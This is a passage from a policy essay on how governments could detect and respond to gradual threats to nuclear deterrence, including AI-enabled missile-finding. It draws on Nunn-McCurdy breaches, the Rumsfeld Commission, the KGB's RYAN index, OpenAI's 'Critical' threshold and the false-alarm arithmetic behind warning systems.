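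The program's record looks good. A separate intelligence team reconstructed every patrol and checked whether any Soviet ship, submarine or aircraft had been nearby. It found that the Soviets had tried to track American missile submarines but never succeeded during the Cold War. Ravnus writes that outside reviewers, including the CIA, never refuted the program's conclusions. But he and McHugh both worked for the program, and most of the results are secret. A program whose reports are always reassuring is easy to cut, and after the Soviet Union collapsed, the Navy ended the intelligence work and cut the funding for the rest.

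Self-testing could reveal gains in detection that come from better software, because the staff already test detection software in each investigation. According to Ravnus, they were the first to use a mathematical method called the fast Fourier transform to process signals from many underwater microphones in real time. A modern team could give recordings of its own submarines to the best available AI and see what it found, perhaps before any rival had tried. The result is only reassuring if the team's AI and sensor data are about as good as the rival's, so a country far behind in AI could pass all its own tests and still be in danger.

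### Staging the attack

A secret test may convince engineers but not the officials who control the money. In June 1997 the American military gave those officials a more vivid demonstration with an exercise called Eligible Receiver. A team from the National Security Agency played hackers working for North Korea, using only publicly available tools. Within days it had broken into the networks of Pacific Command in Hawaii and of the Pentagon's main command center, and few of the defenders noticed. The team also attacked the power grid, but only in simulation.

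The exercise showed senior officials that nobody was responsible for defending the Pentagon's networks as a whole. In February 1998, as the United States prepared for possible air strikes on Iraq, someone broke into dozens of military computers. Officials suspected Iraq, but the culprits were two California teenagers and an Israeli hacker who had coached them. The Pentagon did not set up a task force to defend its networks until that December, and the real break-in probably added the urgency to do so. The task force later grew into part of Cyber Command.

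Skeptics complained that the Pentagon cited the exercise as proof of the danger while keeping the details secret. Such secrecy is hard to avoid, because a full account of how the team got in would help real attackers. Officials who stage an attack also choose its conditions, so they can make almost any system look weak.

A similar exercise would work well for software that finds missiles. A government could send its missile trucks out on a normal patrol, give a team that week's satellite images and the best AI model it has, and ask where the trucks went. A minister would find a map with every truck marked harder to ignore than an estimate. A failure by the team would show much less, since a rival might have better images or a better model.

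### Making someone sign

Unlike Eligible Receiver, a legal trigger obliges the government to act. The Nunn-McCurdy Act of 1982 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress when a major weapon's unit cost passes set limits. Growth of 25 percent over the current estimate, or 50 percent over the original one, is a "critical" breach. Under a 2009 amendment, the Pentagon must then end the program unless it certifies that the weapon is essential to national security and meets several other conditions. This makes termination the default, whereas friction normally protects whatever already exists.

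The cost of a defense program tends to grow gradually, and for years the Pentagon could avoid breaching the Nunn-McCurdy Act's limit on that growth by updating the program's cost estimate before costs reached the limit. The law compared costs only with the current estimate until Congress added a comparison with the original one in the defense act for fiscal 2006, so updating the estimate no longer hid earlier growth. The change put eleven more programs in breach, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Nunn-McCurdy Act*.

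The same rule could apply to nuclear forces. Suppose the defense secretary had to report to Congress whenever the number of warheads expected to survive an attack fell 15 percent below the latest baseline or 30 percent below the original one. Suppose also that the number starts at 200 and falls by 4 percent a year, and that officials reset the baseline every three years. The number would fall by only 11.5 percent between resets, so it would never reach the 15 percent limit. It would pass the 30 percent limit only in the ninth year, when 139 warheads would survive, and the secretary would then have to report.

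The Nunn-McCurdy Act rarely ends a weapons program. There were 37 breaches of its cost-growth limits from 2007 to 2015, 24 of them critical. POGO, a group that campaigns against government waste, counts four programs that ended as a result. The threat of a breach may still have made managers more careful. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2025) reports an average of about 5.7 breaches a year in the 13 years from 1997 and 2.4 a year in the ten years from 2012. Tight budgets and fewer new programs could also explain much of the decline.

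The Sentinel, which will replace the Minuteman ICBM, shows that a program can survive a large cost overrun when it is too important to cancel. The Air Force found in December 2023 that the missile was in critical cost breach and notified Congress on January 18, 2024, when the overrun was 37 percent. Less than three weeks later, The Washington Times (2024) reported that the program was widely expected to be spared. The Pentagon certified it in July, although the estimated cost had risen to $140.9 billion, 81 percent more than the 2020 estimate. The Pentagon attributed most of the growth to the launch facilities and the work of converting them.

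The breach made officials examine the program, but it could not make them consider cancelling it. The Pentagon withdrew its approval for full development and ordered the Air Force to restructure the program, and officials had to reconsider requirements such as the size of the launch control centers. GAO warns in *Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Modernization Faces Critical Risks and Opportunities* (2026) that the cost remains uncertain and that the old missiles may have to serve until 2050, 14 years longer than planned. In September 2026 the general in charge expected a new approval by the end of the year. He also told reporters that "I don't think we're anywhere near a number right now," according to Military Times' *Sentinel ICBM achieves vertical stacking ahead of 2027 initial flight testing* (2026).

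A fixed threshold also encourages people to change their plans just to stay under it. The manager of a Marine Corps attack helicopter program reportedly cut the planned purchase from 105 aircraft to 58 to avoid a critical breach. A program can also breach the threshold when nothing has gone wrong. The Pentagon cut an order for small bombs from 24,000 to 12,600 because it thought it needed fewer. The price of each bomb fell from $24,000 to $23,000, but the development costs were divided among fewer bombs, so the official unit cost rose by 17 percent, which counted as a breach.

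A rival could also game a threshold, either by stopping just short of it or by improving something it does not measure, as the United States did when it fitted new fuzes under New START. Keeping the threshold secret would make this harder, but then voters and most members of Congress could not tell when officials had ignored it.

For software, the larger difficulty is measuring the threat. Pentagon auditors can add up contracts, but no rival publishes how many missile trucks its software can find. The Nunn-McCurdy Act also exempts highly sensitive classified programs, and almost everything about the survival of nuclear forces would qualify. A similar law for survivability would therefore need figures from a government's tests of its own forces, and a small group of legislators with security clearances to receive them.

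### OpenAI's "Critical" level

AI companies can measure their software directly because they own it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards each requires. The top level for hacking, "Critical", covers models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI first treated a model as "High", one level lower, in February 2026. On August 7 it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for the unreleased GPT-6 Astra, and it paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. On September 1 it confirmed that Astra was Critical.

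OpenAI began releasing the model two days later. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers can use its full abilities. Whether OpenAI ignored its tripwire depends on what the tripwire was for. The company had promised adequate safeguards and did add some. But it wrote the rule, ran the tests and judged the safeguards itself, and it had a strong commercial reason to release the model. Like the Pentagon with Sentinel, it treated a crossed threshold as a reason to add conditions rather than stop. A tripwire would constrain a project more if someone without a stake in it had to approve going ahead.

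The Critical designation was also late as a warning for anyone with nuclear forces to protect. Astra reached that level about seven months after OpenAI's first "High" model, while new submarines take years to build. And the test measured hacking ability, which matters for the networks that carry launch orders but is little guide to whether a model could find a missile truck in a satellite image. A government could test each new model on that task, using its own trucks as targets.

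Other governments can at least learn from public designations what AI can now do. A military model would not be announced this way, but rivals that agreed to stop at a threshold would each need to see the other's progress. Barnett and Scher point out a related difficulty with threats of sabotage, which is that AI projects would need enough security to keep criminals and terrorists from stealing their models, but not so much that rival governments could no longer monitor the projects.

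### Asking a commission

If nobody can measure a threat, a government can ask experts to judge it. In 1995 American intelligence agencies estimated that no additional country would build a missile in the next 15 years that could reach the mainland United States. Republicans in Congress thought the estimate complacent and created a commission of nine experts under Donald Rumsfeld, a former defense secretary. On July 15, 1998, the commission reported unanimously that North Korea or Iran could have such a missile within about five years of deciding to build one. It added that the United States might not know when that decision had been made and could get little or no warning.

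The military leadership was not persuaded. On August 24 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, General Hugh Shelton, wrote to a senator that he and his colleagues remained confident of getting the necessary warning. A week later North Korea fired a three-stage rocket over Japan. The rocket failed to put a satellite into orbit, but American analysts had not expected a third stage.

Even together, the report and the launch had no immediate effect in the Senate. In May, before either, a bill to deploy a national missile defense had fallen one vote short of the 60 needed to end debate, and on September 9 it fell one vote short again. The larger change came over the winter, when the Clinton administration added $6.6 billion to its plans for missile defense in January 1999 and the Senate passed a revised bill in March by 97 votes to 3. The commission had given people a way to interpret the launch, as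 NSC-68 had done for the invasion of South Korea. Its report probably would not have achieved as much without the launch.

The obvious objection to commissions is that they can inflate threats, as Team B did in 1976. The Rumsfeld Commission was more balanced. One of its members, the physicist Richard Garwin, opposed the missile defense plans of the time and still signed the report. North Korea did not test an ICBM until July 2017, nineteen years after the report. The forecast of five years started from a country's decision to build a missile, so the long wait does not prove it wrong. But the forecast was hard to disprove, and politicians tended to repeat "five years" without the condition.

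A commission could assess hidden software by considering what a rival could do with its known satellites, chips and engineers. The Rumsfeld Commission reasoned similarly about missile parts and foreign help. This method makes it easy to exaggerate the threat, because experts can rarely rule out a program that leaves no trace. Appointing members who disagree, as in 1998, would help, as would requiring them to name the evidence that would change their minds. Commissions also dissolve after they report, so they would not track later improvements in the software.

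### A single score for the danger

The Soviet Union tried to combine everything it knew into a permanent warning system called RYAN, a Russian abbreviation for "nuclear missile attack". Officers abroad watched for signs that the West was preparing a surprise attack, and a computer model compared the strength of the two sides. According to the Wilson Center's *Forecasting Nuclear War*, the KGB worked on RYAN with East German intelligence between 1981 and 1989.

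The National Interest's *In 1983, America and Russia Almost Slipped Into a Nuclear War* explains that the model assigned the United States a strength of 100 and scored the Soviet Union against that. Its designers thought a large enough American lead might tempt Washington to strike first. Business Insider, summarizing a declassified American report, describes a database of more than 40,000 weighted elements and over 200 KGB employees whose only job was entering data. A score of 60 or more meant the Soviet Union was safe. By 1984 the score had reportedly fallen to 45. A score below 40 would have meant warning the leadership that the country's security could no longer be guaranteed, and one source claimed a Soviet first strike would have followed within weeks.

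Much of this is uncertain. Some historians argue that the computer system barely worked before 1984 and may never have become fully operational, so it could not have brought the world close to war in 1983, as popular accounts claim it did. If the scores are right, though, the model may have been partly correct, because American missiles were becoming able to destroy most Soviet silos. The mistake was to treat Soviet weakness as evidence of a coming attack, when no Western government was planning one.

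The officers abroad made the false alarms worse. They counted lit windows in government buildings at night and were told to track the price hospitals paid for blood, although British donors are not paid. Moscow required them to report alarming signs, including ones they doubted. Jones (2014), in *The Vicious Circle of Intelligence*, quotes Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain, as saying that headquarters became "duly alarmed by what they reported and demanded more." The KGB got money for 300 new posts to do this work, according to Unredacted (2014). Unredacted also finds hints in the East German files that both services worried about a lack of "clear-headedness".

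The advantage of an index for a gradual threat is that it can measure the total danger, not just the latest step. But averaging can hide the danger that matters. Suppose an index gives equal weight to submarines, missile trucks, silos and the communications that carry launch orders, and each scores 80. If a rival's hackers learn to block every order, the communications score drops to zero and the index falls to 60, which was RYAN's safe level, even though no missile could be launched. The index also wouldn't reflect the hacking unless someone had already discovered it and entered it into the data.

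### When most alarms are false

Any of these devices will sometimes give a false alarm, and when the danger is rare, most alarms will be false. Suppose a rival has a 2 percent chance each year of achieving a breakout, meaning the ability to destroy nearly all of a country's nuclear weapons. Suppose also that a warning system detects 80 percent of breakouts and gives a false alarm in 10 percent of the years without one. In 1,000 such years there would be 20 breakouts, and the system would catch 16 of them. It would also give 98 false alarms in the other 980 years. Of the 114 alarms, 16 would be real, or about 14 percent.

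Officials who served for 30 years could expect about three false alarms and would have a 38 percent chance of seeing at least one real one. They would probably learn to ignore the system, like the villagers in the fable of the boy who cried wolf, which the Wilson Center's *Crying Wolf?* uses to introduce the history of RYAN. Making the system stricter would help only somewhat, because it would also miss more breakouts. If it gave false alarms in 2 percent of quiet years and caught 60 percent of breakouts, 38 percent of its alarms would be real, but it would miss eight breakouts in 1,000 years instead of four.

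A 14 percent chance that an alarm is real is too high to ignore but far too low to justify drastic action. A response is justified if, when the alarm is real, it would prevent at least seven times as much harm as the response itself causes. Sending an extra submarine to sea or moving missile trucks out of their bases easily meets that standard, as long as it lasts weeks and not years. A first strike does not, since about six times out of seven it would start a nuclear war over a mistake. Giving computers or junior officers the power to launch is also a bad response, because it makes the next false alarm more dangerous.

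The most useful response to an alarm is to check it another way. The table assumes that each further check is independent and as reliable as the first alarm.

| Alarms that agree | Chance that the breakout is real | Response that fits |
|---|---|---|
| One | 14% | Disperse some forces for a few weeks and order a separate check |
| Two | 57% | Pay for decoys and start work on slower countermeasures |
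| Three | 91% | Fund the full countermeasure program and confront the rival |

The hard part is getting sources that are independent of each other, as it was with the reports before Pearl Harbor. A spy's report and a sea trial are less likely to share a mistake than assessments by two agencies that use the same AI model.

The American system that detected the first Soviet bomb test had already produced 111 false alarms, which shows that people can tolerate many of them. Checking an alert was routine and cheap, and it could not start a war.

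A government could arrange its first response to a counterforce alarm in the same way. The extra patrol and the separate check would go ahead automatically, and an official who wanted to cancel them would have to sign an explanation, as the Nunn-McCurdy Act requires a signature to keep an overpriced weapon. The official could still sign, as the Pentagon did for Sentinel, but the signed explanation would show that someone had raised the question.
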